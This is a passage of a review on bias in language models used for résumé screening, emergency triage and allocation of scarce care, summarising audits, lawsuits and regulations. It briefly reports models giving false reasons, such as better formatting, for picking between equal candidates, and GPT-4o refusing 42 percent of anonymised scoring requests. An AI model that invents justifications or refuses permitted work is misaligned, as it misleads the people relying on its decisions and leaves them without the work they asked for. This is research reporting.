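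An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés. The model gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. Black names can have a small overall advantage even if Black men are penalized, because higher scores for Black women can outweigh the penalty. Gao and colleagues do not report the racial gap separately for men and women, so their results cannot rule out a penalty for Black men.

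According to Keita and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt contained realistic context. Gaps then reached 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates, four times the largest racial gap in the table. Tests with short, artificial prompts may therefore understate how much a candidate's name affects a hiring tool's decisions in practice.

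The same model can also favour women in one decision and men in another. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills but different signs of gender and ethnicity. They asked five models to estimate a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent. As an ordinary recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated salaries $899 higher for men on average, although Gao and colleagues found that it was more likely to offer women an interview.

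Part of the salary gap comes from wording. The men's versions used words such as "technical" and the women's used words such as "understanding", as real résumés and references often do. In a smaller test on 300 résumés with identical descriptions, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. An employer who tests only the shortlist would miss any such difference in pay.

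### Japan and India

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) found that language models favoured women when scoring résumés in Japanese. Five models scored 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 men's and 12 women's first names, with all instructions in Japanese. Résumés with women's names scored an average of 0.162 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10, equivalent to one extra point for about one résumé in six. The preference was clear in four models and uncertain in Llama 3.3 70B. A model that copied Japanese employers would probably have favoured men, since women hold only about 11 percent of managerial positions in Japan. However, the résumés were American ones that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had converted to Japanese language and layout, so the careers they described were not Japanese.

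The researchers then told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender, which made no significant difference. Removing the name did eliminate the preference, because the man's and woman's versions were then identical. Real résumés can contain other clues to gender, such as hobbies, so hiding the name may not be enough. Replacing the name with a placeholder also caused GPT-4o to refuse 42 percent of those requests.

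In 17 percent of the pairs of identical versions, the models gave the same prompt two different scores, even at temperature zero. A candidate's result may therefore depend on chance as well as on the résumé, and running each prompt only once cannot separate the two effects.

Roy and colleagues tested whether four models scored résumés differently by caste in India. They put 80 names on each of 210 résumés for 14 jobs. Some surnames were common among the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups with constitutional protection, and these were compared with other surnames. Scores did not differ significantly between the two types of surname, but scores for the same résumé could still vary widely from name to name. For one weakened résumé in information technology, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 out of 100 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. The researchers picked out such cases afterwards and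 found others in the opposite direction, so these cases are evidence of unstable scores rather than of caste bias. Roy and colleagues also cite earlier Indian studies with conflicting results. One found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, and another, which changed the names in interview transcripts, found no significant effect.

The order of the résumés affected the models' choices much more than the surnames did. All four models chose the stronger of two candidates more often when that candidate came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the stronger candidate less than half the time when that candidate came first. In Rozado's experiments and in those of Vohra and Ravikiran, the models favoured the candidate who came first, so an employer cannot assume which position a given model will favour.

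*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. The researchers, most of whom work for the staffing firm ManpowerGroup in India, used an embedding model to rank 100 invented candidates. When they added signs of gender, age, residence, language or disability, the changes in scores and shortlists stayed within the researchers' limits. Some ranking measures gave borderline warnings, but one of these was for the neutral résumés, which contained no such signs.

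### Choosing the better candidate

A tool that chose candidates at random would show no callback gap, so equal treatment alone does not make a tool useful. Castleman and colleagues tested whether models pick the better of two candidates. For each of 186 job advertisements, they had a model write a résumé that met every requirement, then removed some required qualifications or added some preferred ones so that one candidate in each pair was clearly better on paper. The nine models tested could choose either candidate or decline to choose.

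When the candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better one in 90 percent of pairs, GPT-5 in 86.5 percent and GPT-4o-mini in 54.5 percent. When they differed by three, the figures rose to 99, 98.5 and 91.5 percent. Larger and newer models generally did better, so the best current ones probably exceed these scores. But the task was easier than real hiring, where one candidate often has more experience and the other better skills. On real résumés that people had posted online, the models' accuracy was about nine percentage points lower.

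Most of the models made over 80 percent of their mistakes by refusing to choose rather than by choosing the weaker candidate. A recruiter who reads the undecided cases can correct such a refusal, but software that advances only clear winners will drop a qualified applicant.

Castleman and colleagues also had models choose between equally qualified candidates. When forced to choose, the models generally selected White men least often, though GPT-5 selected all groups at almost the same rate. Letting the models decline only partly helped, because many still chose someone and sometimes gave a false reason, such as better formatting.

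The form of the answer affects accuracy as well as fairness. In Roy and colleagues' tests for a software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when they removed three required qualifications, and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones. When they asked for a yes or no instead of a score, the model shortlisted every version every time.

An accurate model may still weigh candidates' attributes differently from an employer's recruiters. Researchers measured how much weight a model gave to several attributes by testing it on invented profiles, based on a European freelance marketplace, that covered every combination of those attributes. The model relied mainly on skills and experience and on average discriminated little against minorities, but the same qualifications counted for more in some demographic groups than in others. Bertrand and Mullainathan had found a similar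 pattern among employers, who rewarded a better résumé more when the applicant's name sounded White. The researchers plan to collect human results for the freelance experiment but have none yet, so it cannot show whether recruiters would weigh the same profiles differently.

Many applicants now write their résumés with a language model, and a screening model might prefer résumés written in its own style. Castleman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write the résumés and found that neither model was consistently more accurate on résumés it had written. This does not show whether the models prefer their own style, because the same model wrote both résumés in each pair, so any preference would have helped both candidates equally. A proper test would compare two résumés with the same qualifications, one written by the screening model and one by a person or another model.

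### Recruiters who work with the tool

In most firms a person still makes the final decision, so the fairness of the result depends on how recruiters use the model's advice. Kaya and Bogers studied this at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. The search results hide names, photographs and gender. Since 2023, a recommender system has given recruiters an optional list of 100 candidates for each job. The system matches the text of CVs to that of the job advertisement and is not a chatbot.

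The researchers divided the share of women in the database who were candidates for contact by the equivalent share of men, so that 1 means equal rates. Over 27 months and 58,765 jobs, the results were as follows:

| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| The recommender alone, if Jobindex had contacted its top candidates | 0.70 |
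| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations | 0.85 |

Recruiters who looked at the list contacted women from it at 0.79 times the rate for men. When they then searched for themselves, the ratio rose to 0.88, higher than for recruiters who had skipped the list. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together produced the fairest results. But recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the job's industry and how difficult it seemed, so the jobs where they used it may have differed from those where they didn't. The ratio also compares contacted people with everyone in the database, not with those qualified for the job. If more of the vacancies were for electricians than for nurses, the ratio would fall below 1 even if recruiters treated men and women equally.

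Human reviewers can also pass on a model's bias. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025) in which biased recommendations from a language model changed the decisions of people screening résumés. Kaya and Bogers cite another, by Dell'Acqua, in which experienced recruiters did worse with a high-quality AI than inexperienced ones did, apparently because they paid less attention.

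These results may be consistent with the Danish ones. Jobindex expects its recruiters to contact 15 to 25 people for each job and lets them search the whole database, so they have a reason and a way to look beyond the list. A manager who sees only the model's top five candidates cannot choose anyone it left out. An employer who relies on human review as a safeguard should therefore test the decisions people make with the tool, including with a version that has a known bias, to see whether they notice the bias.

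### One model used by many employers

Gaps of one or two percentage points can do more harm when many employers use the same model, because the employers share its errors and an applicant who tries elsewhere gets no independent judgement. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about 10 percent of the Black-named candidates and 8 percent of the White-named ones. If ten employers with similar vacancies all use it with the same instructions, and it gives each applicant the same answer every time, 10 percent of the Black-named applicants get no interview at any of them, compared with 8 percent of the White-named ones. In two groups of 100,000 applicants each, that leaves 2,000 more Black-named applicants without an interview.

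Employers also differ in their biases. Kline and colleagues point out that workers can avoid some discrimination by applying elsewhere if only certain companies discriminate. In their experiment, some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so applicants of either sex could find one that favoured them. If every employer used DeepSeek V3.1 as Gao and colleagues did, women would have the same 2.12-point advantage everywhere, and men could not find an employer that favoured them.

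The example assumes the worst case. Employers advertise different jobs, write their own instructions and set their own cut-offs, and the random variation in the Japanese scores suggests that even a single model does not always repeat its decision. Kline and colleagues also found that racial gaps varied little between the outside systems that ran companies' hiring websites, which suggests that shared software was not the main source of discrimination at that time. A shared model also has the advantage that its developer can correct a fault for every customer at once, although an update can introduce a fault just as widely.

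### What the law compares

The American lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* may decide how far the maker of such shared software is responsible for discrimination. Workday sells hiring software that ranks and matches applicants. According to *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026), the plaintiff says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him. The case now includes claims of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability.

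In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge objected that this position would instead expose a Californian company to the laws of every other state and country (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). The ruling does not establish that Workday's software discriminated.

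The dispute has since turned to whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the proposed classes for the other claims could include millions. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to reject those classes and break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenged" and says that each of its more than 11,500 customers chooses and configures the disputed features. If customers' settings differ greatly, a finding about one employer may not apply to another. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that the hearing is set for March 9, 2027, and that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

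American law applies two tests for discrimination. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of race or sex. Paired audits are designed to detect this, though Kline and colleagues note that it is unclear whether such evidence could win a case by itself. A rule that is the same for everyone can also be unlawful if it has a disparate impact, meaning that it excludes one group far more often and is not sufficiently related to the job. As a rough guide, regulators consider a selection procedure suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of another's (the four-fifths rule).

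The two tests can give different results. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, Black-named applicants were contacted at about 92 percent of the rate for White-named ones, so the average gap passes the four-fifths rule even though the name alone caused it. GPT-3.5-turbo also passes on race, with a ratio of 98 percent. Claude 3 Haiku is the only model in the table that fails. It advanced about 22 percent of men and 28 percent of women, a ratio of 79 percent.

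New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor compares the selection rates or scores of groups defined by sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer publishes a summary. Like the four-fifths rule, the audit compares outcomes, but the law sets no minimum ratio that a tool must reach. Mills reports that the maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day and that a state audit in December 2025 found problems with the city's enforcement.

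The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk. Gao and colleagues summarise the resulting duties as continued monitoring and a conformity assessment, which checks a system against the Act's requirements. Developers have to look for biases that could lead to discrimination under existing EU law, so the benchmark is again equal treatment, and the Act doesn't set a permitted gap in callback rates between groups. It also requires documentation and human oversight. An amendment has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Existing bans on discrimination apply in the meantime.

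None of these laws requires a hiring tool to match public opinion. If a tool learned discriminatory patterns from an employer's past decisions, matching those decisions would not protect it.

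## Medical triage: how urgently a patient is rated

An emergency department cannot treat everyone at once, so a nurse or physician first rates how urgently each patient needs care. Many hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels. Level 1 is for patients who need immediate treatment to stay alive, and level 2 is for those at high risk of getting worse. The other levels depend mainly on how many resources, such as blood tests or scans, the patient will probably need: two or more for level 3, one for level 4 and none for level 5. The nurse or physician usually has only the patient's main complaint, a pain score, and vital signs such as heart rate, temperature and oxygen level.

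Under-triage can delay treatment for a life-threatening illness, while over-triage takes staff and beds from sicker patients and adds to crowding. According to *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, most patients fall in the middle of the scale, where a small change in the rating can greatly change the wait.

A hospital tool advises trained staff, who can see the patient and overrule it. The EU's AI Act classifies both emergency triage systems and hiring tools as high-risk. A chatbot used at home advises the patient directly on whether to stay at home, see a doctor or go to an emergency department, usually without vital signs or test results. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which about one in six American adults consulted chatbots for health information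 at least once a month.

The benchmark for both kinds of product is clinical need rather than public opinion, and clinicians' ratings measure that need imperfectly. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that Black and Hispanic patients often receive less urgent ratings than White patients. Real patients differ in many ways besides race, so such research cannot isolate the effect of race as cleanly as a paired audit can.

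### Agreement with clinicians

Nedos and colleagues gave seven models the records of 39,375 patients from a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, and compared the models' ESI levels with those that 25 emergency physicians had assigned. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts a two-level disagreement four times as much as a one-level disagreement. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. DeepSeek v3.1 scored 0.467 and Gemini 2.5 scored 0.465, which is moderate agreement, while GPT-5 Instant scored 0.176. DeepSeek matched the physicians' level exactly for about 62 percent of patients.

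On average, the models rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did. Some of the disagreement may come from missing information, because the physicians could examine the patients, while the models had only what the physicians wrote down. A model that over-triages is not necessarily cautious in other decisions. GPT-5 Instant recommended admission for fewer than a quarter of the patients whom the physicians admitted.

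*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) also found that the same model can err in opposite directions at different hospitals. Compared with nurses' ratings at an American hospital, GPT-4o under-triaged 32 percent of patients and over-triaged 11 percent. Compared with Korean records that experts had rechecked, it under-triaged 13 percent and over-triaged 35 percent. Lee and colleagues point out that triage practice varies between hospitals and that staff learn much of it on the job, so it is unlikely to appear in a model's training text.

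### Chatbots that advise patients at home

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases, made 16 versions of each, and collected 960 answers. The tool had to choose one of four levels, from monitoring symptoms at home to going to the emergency department immediately. It under-triaged 33 of 64 emergencies (52 percent) by advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also over-triaged 65 percent of the cases that needed only monitoring at home, though it never told those patients to go to an emergency department.

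The 52 percent comes from four case descriptions, two of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma descriptions account for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reaction and a torn aorta, the tool under-triaged no cases.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the original cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the same four emergencies, the models under-triaged 17 percent of the time with the original prompt. The rate was 50 percent when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's style and let the models answer freely, and 21 percent when they asked for a single-letter answer to the same rewritten messages.

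All the free-text errors were recommendations to get care the same day, which the graders counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". Most of the free-text answers on these emergencies also included advice to go to the emergency department under certain conditions, such as a high glucose reading. The physician who checked a sample of the answers doubted that the asthma case had to count as an emergency, since the patient could still speak in full sentences. The 52 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in ordinary use. But the models wrote new answers for each format, so the experiment cannot show how much of the change came from the grading and how much from different advice.

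Newer models seem to miss fewer serious cases. In 2023, *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* found that ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe advice for 15 of 37 emergency patients (41 percent) and ChatGPT 4.0 for eight (22 percent). *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, from November 2026, found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8 percent of high-risk respiratory cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16 percent and Grok 4.1 22 percent. The two studies used different cases, so the figures do not measure how much models improved. The mix of cases also affects overall accuracy. Six models averaged 89 percent in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, but half the cases were emergencies, so a model that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50 percent.

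All these tests give the model a complete description, but real patients often leave things out. Bean and colleagues had 1,298 British adults decide what to do about illnesses described to them. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the comparison group, whatever source the person would normally use at home. Given the full descriptions, the models alone chose the right level of care 56 percent of the time. People using the models did so at most about 44 percent of the time, which was no better than the comparison group, and they were worse than that group at naming a relevant illness.

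The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the person's first message left out information the model needed. Separately, two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information.

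### Race, sex, income and housing

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) began the best-known audit of demographic effects with *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*. They used a language model to write 500 emergency cases and made 24 versions of each, one with no social description and 23 with a label such as Black, homeless, transgender or high-income. Nine models then decided whether the case was urgent, which tests to order, where to treat the patient and whether to recommend a mental health assessment.

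Across all the models, labelling a patient as Black, Native American, homeless or transgender raised the chance of an urgent rating by 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points, but only two of the nine models showed a significant difference in urgency when analysed separately. The labels had a far larger effect on whether models recommended a mental health assessment. GPT-4o, for example, was 73 percent more likely to recommend one for a patient labelled homeless than for the same patient without a label.

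The version published in April 2025 covered 1,000 cases, 32 patient backgrounds and more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times more often than clinically indicated. It also reports that they recommended more CT and MRI scans for patients labelled as high-income, and often only basic tests or none for low- and middle-income patients.

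There could be medical reasons for some of these differences. Homelessness makes it harder to recover after leaving hospital, so admitting a homeless patient sooner can be good care. But a rich patient and a poor patient with the same head injury need the same scan. A doctor may also have reason to ask a transgender patient about depression, but that does not justify ordering assessments six times as often as indicated. Omar and colleagues compared the models' answers with physicians' judgements and with the unlabelled cases, and concluded that clinical reasoning and guidelines did not support differences of this size.

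Lee and colleagues studied sex and race together, using the records of 205 real emergency patients. They made 12 versions of each record by combining two sexes with six racial groups. After they dropped patients whose data were mostly missing, 2,280 versions remained. The table gives the average ESI level assigned by each of seven models, where a lower number is more urgent.

| Model | Men | Women | Most urgent group | Least urgent group |
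|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.48 | 2.49 | American Indian and Native Hawaiian men (2.46) | White men (2.52) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.86 | 2.87 | Hispanic men (2.81) | Black men (2.90) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.76 | 2.65 | Native Hawaiian women (2.38) | White men (3.05) |
| GPT-4o | 3.02 | 3.06 | Hispanic men (2.89) | American Indian men and women (3.18) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.59 | 2.44 | Native Hawaiian women (2.17) | American Indian men (2.80) |
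| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2.95 | 2.68 | Black women (2.52) | Asian and White men (3.10) |
| o3-mini | 2.87 | 2.87 | Native Hawaiian women (2.84) | Native Hawaiian men (2.91) |

Race made a significant difference in five models. Sex made a significant difference in three, all of which rated women as more urgent. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant differences. The widest gap, in GPT-4o-mini, was two thirds of a level, the same as moving two in every three patients by one level. Lee and colleagues write that White men were the lowest priority in every model, but their results show this for only two models, with a tie in a third.

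All five models with a significant effect of race rated Black patients as more urgent than White patients of the same sex. This reverses the pattern reported among clinicians, so the models do not simply reproduce human bias. Lee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that safety training may have caused the difference. That explanation would fit the preference for Black-named applicants in several hiring audits.

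The ESI has no separate rules for race or sex. Some women could still justifiably be rated more urgent than men with the same symptoms, because abdominal pain in a woman may come from a complication of pregnancy. This could not explain why Claude 3 Sonnet rated Hispanic women 0.38 levels more urgent than Hispanic men but White women only 0.10 levels more urgent than White men, since the symptoms were identical in every group.

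### How the patient writes

Two patients with the same symptoms may describe them differently. For *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite medical cases in an emotional, colloquial tone or an anxious, hesitant one. Other versions swapped the patient's gender or removed all signs of it. Five models and ten physicians judged whether each patient could manage at home, needed to see someone in person, or needed a test or referral. The majority view of three physicians on the original case counted as the correct answer.

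On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7 percent of the time and the physicians 90.5 percent, although the physicians had an advantage because they helped set the standard. The emotional tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16. MedGemma, a model built for medicine, never lost more than four points but started with the lowest accuracy. Most models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewriting the cases often made this worse.

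A patient who sounds frightened may be in more pain, so tone can carry medical information. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority advice stayed the same after the rewriting. Averaged over all four kinds of change, accuracy still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The physicians' accuracy changed by less than one point, but this is partly because the analysis kept only cases on which they had been consistent. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) had also found models more sensitive than clinicians to gender and writing style. If social groups tend to write differently, this sensitivity could produce unequal advice that an audit of names or labels would miss.

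Remarks by relatives or friends can also affect the advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this in borderline cases, where two neighbouring urgency levels were acceptable. When they added relatives or friends who played down the symptoms, the share of answers in which ChatGPT Health changed its rating rose from 3 to 13 percent.

### Why audits of names find so little

In their triage test, Vohra and Ravikiran indicated race and gender only through names and found almost no difference in the ratings of five recent models. Omar and colleagues stated the patient's group outright, including groups that a name can't indicate, such as homeless or high-income patients. They also compared labelled cases with unlabelled ones. A model may treat an added label as relevant because someone chose to include it, whereas every patient has a name. Rozado's experiments also suggest that labels have a stronger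 effect than names, since models treated ethnic groups differently only when the file stated their ethnicity.

The two audits also tested different recommendations. Vohra and Ravikiran tested only urgency, where Omar and colleagues found the smallest effects. Labels may influence urgency ratings less than mental health referrals because vital signs and symptoms constrain the ratings more. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, also found effects concentrated in mental health referrals, using 100 cases from digestive clinics. The odds of a model recommending such a referral were 49 percent higher for low-income patients and 63 percent higher for Black homeless patients than for unlabelled ones.

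The direction of these effects is less consistent. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 100 emergency cases of dizziness. The models recommended mental health referrals 9 percentage points less often for Black homeless patients than for patients with no sociodemographic label, and brain scans 4 points more often for low-income patients. A hospital could not correct for such effects by adjusting every recommendation for a group in the same direction.

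The age of the models may matter too. Omar and colleagues ran their first audit in September 2024, and in Lee and colleagues' study, the two models that showed no significant differences were the newest of the seven. But none of these studies tested older and newer models on the same cases with both names and labels, so we cannot tell how much each cause contributes to the disagreement.

Some audits also find no clear difference between groups because they are small. The first version of Omar and colleagues' audit had 4,500 urgency ratings for each group, enough to detect a difference of under two percentage points. In a smaller audit, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0 percent of Black patients and 14.3 percent of White patients, but the data are compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 points lower to 14 points higher. In one ketoacidosis case, the tool under-triaged the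 patient in four of the eight versions with a Black patient and one of the eight with a White patient. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide more than a quarter of the time.

### Safeguards and their measured effects

Removing the patient's sex from paired cases makes them identical, as removing names does with résumés, but it can make the advice worse for everyone. Gourabathina and colleagues excluded cases in which gender was medically relevant, yet removing signs of gender from the rest still lowered DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy by more than 12 points. Lee and colleagues warn that demographic details are sometimes clinically useful. Removing them also leaves the patient's writing style unchanged.

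In Lee and colleagues' audit, asking models to reason step by step reduced the differences between groups. The gap between Claude 3 Sonnet's ratings of men and women fell from 0.27 levels to 0.03, and GPT-4o-mini's widest gap between groups fell from two thirds of a level to less than a quarter of a level. Race still made a significant difference to the ratings from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Reasoning also lowered GPT-4o's exact agreement with the American nurses from 57 to 51 percent, though the nurses' ratings contain mistakes and agreement with the Korean experts hardly changed.

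Examples from the hospital's own records improved agreement more. When Lee and colleagues showed GPT-4o 40 similar past cases with the nurses' ratings, its under-triage at the American hospital fell from 32 to 14 percent, while over-triage rose from 11 to 18 percent. Such examples could also teach a model the nurses' biases, and the researchers did not repeat the demographic audit with the examples included.

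Fuller clinical information can improve both accuracy and fairness. Tessler and colleagues found smaller differences between groups when the cases contained clearer diagnostic details. Adding vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results raised ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy from 55 to 78 percent. Over-triage of patients who needed only monitoring at home fell from 95 to 34 percent, but under-triage of emergencies rose from 47 to 56 percent, a change that could be due to chance. Irrelevant results can interfere with safety features. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, a message offering crisis support appeared with all 16 answers when the case described only symptoms, but with none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results.

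Better instructions may also help. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon the patient needed care. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0 percent accuracy, compared with at most 86.7 percent in the other formats, and GPT-5.4 reached 88.3 percent, compared with at most 85.8 percent. These results come from a single run, and the researchers did not test whether the instruction affected differences between groups.

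Hospitals can also have a clinician check each rating, but none of these studies measured whether this removes bias from triage. The nearest evidence comes from two studies of other tasks, both cited by Bean and colleagues. Radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and physicians who used a language model made only marginally better diagnoses than those without one. In both studies the AI did better alone than the doctors did with its help, so they must have rejected or misused some correct advice. These results don't show whether doctors would notice biased advice. A nurse cannot tell from a single case whether the model would have rated a patient of another sex or race differently. To find out, the hospital would need to run paired audits of its own tool and compare how often its ratings later proved wrong for each group. People who consult a chatbot at home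 usually have no clinician to check its advice.

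## Scarce care: whose priorities a model applies

Rating a patient's urgency is mostly a clinical question, but choosing who gets the last ventilator or the next kidney depends on value judgments. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) write in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* that "there are no value-free medical criteria for allocation." A model that chooses between these patients applies somebody's priorities, so there is more reason to compare its choices with the public's here than in hiring.

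### The competing principles

Persad and colleagues sort the usual principles for allocating scarce care into four groups. Treating people equally means holding a lottery or serving whoever came first. Favouring the worst off means treating the sickest patients first, or the youngest, who have had the least life. Maximising benefit means saving the most lives or the most years of life. The fourth group rewards social usefulness, for example by giving priority to vaccine workers in a pandemic or to past organ donors.

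Suppose three patients need the only free ventilator and will die without it. Ana is 70, has an 80 percent chance of surviving with it, and would live ten more years if she did. Ben is 30, has a 50 percent chance, and would live 50 more years. Carla, a 45-year-old intensive-care nurse, has a 20 percent chance and would live 35 more years. Saving the most lives favours Ana. Saving the most years favours Ben, who can expect 25 (0.5 × 50), compared with eight for Ana and seven for Carla. Treating the youngest first also favours Ben. Treating the sickest first favours Carla, as does giving priority to the patient whose recovery would most help other patients.

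Persad and colleagues find fault with every principle when it is used alone. A lottery is quick and hard to corrupt, but it may pick someone who would gain four months over someone who would gain 40 years. Serving people in order of arrival favours those who are well informed and can travel quickly. Treating the sickest first can give a scarce liver to a patient who will hardly benefit, and strict priority for the young puts infants ahead of 20-year-olds. Allocating care by social usefulness can reward conformity. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle allocated dialysis machines partly by social worth, and critics objected to their preference for parents and churchgoers.

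The paper recommends combining several principles, with priority for younger people who have not yet lived a complete life. But any combination requires weighting the principles, and the weights cannot be derived from medicine or logic.

### What the public prefers

Keßler and Krumpal (2025), in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, estimated how much weight members of the public give to different patient traits. They asked 1,998 people in North America and Europe to imagine sitting on an ethics committee and to choose which of two patients should get the only ventilator. Each person judged ten pairs. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, a computer drew the patients' eight traits at random so that the effect of each could be estimated separately. The table shows how much each trait changed a patient's chance of getting the ventilator in the five pairs where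 participants had to choose.

| Patient's trait | Compared with | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent chance of survival | 20 percent | +29.9 |
| 50 percent chance of survival | 20 percent | +18.6 |
| Aged 50 | Aged 25 | −11.5 |
| Aged 75 | Aged 25 | −28.3 |
| Has children | No children | +9.4 |
| Vaccinated | Not vaccinated | +7.7 |
| Does volunteer work | Does none | +3.8 |
| Overweight | Not overweight | −3 |
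| Has a disability | No disability | −1 (not significant) |

Whether a patient was already on the ventilator made no difference. Keßler and Krumpal interpret the two largest effects, survival and age, as support for maximising benefit. The preference for the young could also come from sympathy for people who have lived only a few years, which is how Persad and colleagues classify it. The experiment cannot separate the two motives.

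Participants also rated general rules from 1 (not fair at all) to 6 (very fair). Giving priority to patients with the best prognosis scored 5.0, and treating the youngest first scored 4.4. Treating the sickest first scored 4.2, although it often favours the patient with the worst prognosis. A lottery scored lowest, at 2.4. When participants could leave the decision to chance in the other five pairs, they did so 20.3 percent of the time, and 61.6 percent did so at least once. Many people evidently reject a lottery as a general rule but accept it in particular cases.

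The participants came from an online panel and were 36 years old on average. The researchers consider it possible that people favour patients of their own age, but did not test this. If people do, an older sample would show a weaker preference for the young.

### Who gets the kidney

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave language models a similar problem that people had answered in an earlier study. Each of 14 pairs described two patients who needed the same kidney, giving only their age, how much they drank before their diagnosis and how many family members depended on them. Nine pairs differed in a single trait, and five required a trade-off between traits. The researchers gave each model the whole series 60 times at temperature 1, keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation because a human participant would remember them.

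The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, generally agreed with most people in choosing the younger patient and the lighter drinker. They often disagreed with the majority's preference for the patient with more dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the patient with fewer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models chose the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed, but disagreed with most people when age or drinking differed too.

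People chose the less popular patient 17.3 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 0.2 percent (Llama 3.3 70B, 2 of 840 answers) to 6.2 percent (Claude 3.5 Haiku, 52 of 840). These rates seem to count departures from each model's own usual choice, because Claude regularly disagreed with people about dependents and would otherwise have a much higher rate. They therefore measure how consistently each model answers, not how often it agrees with people. The models' low rates match the lack of variety in simulated surveys.

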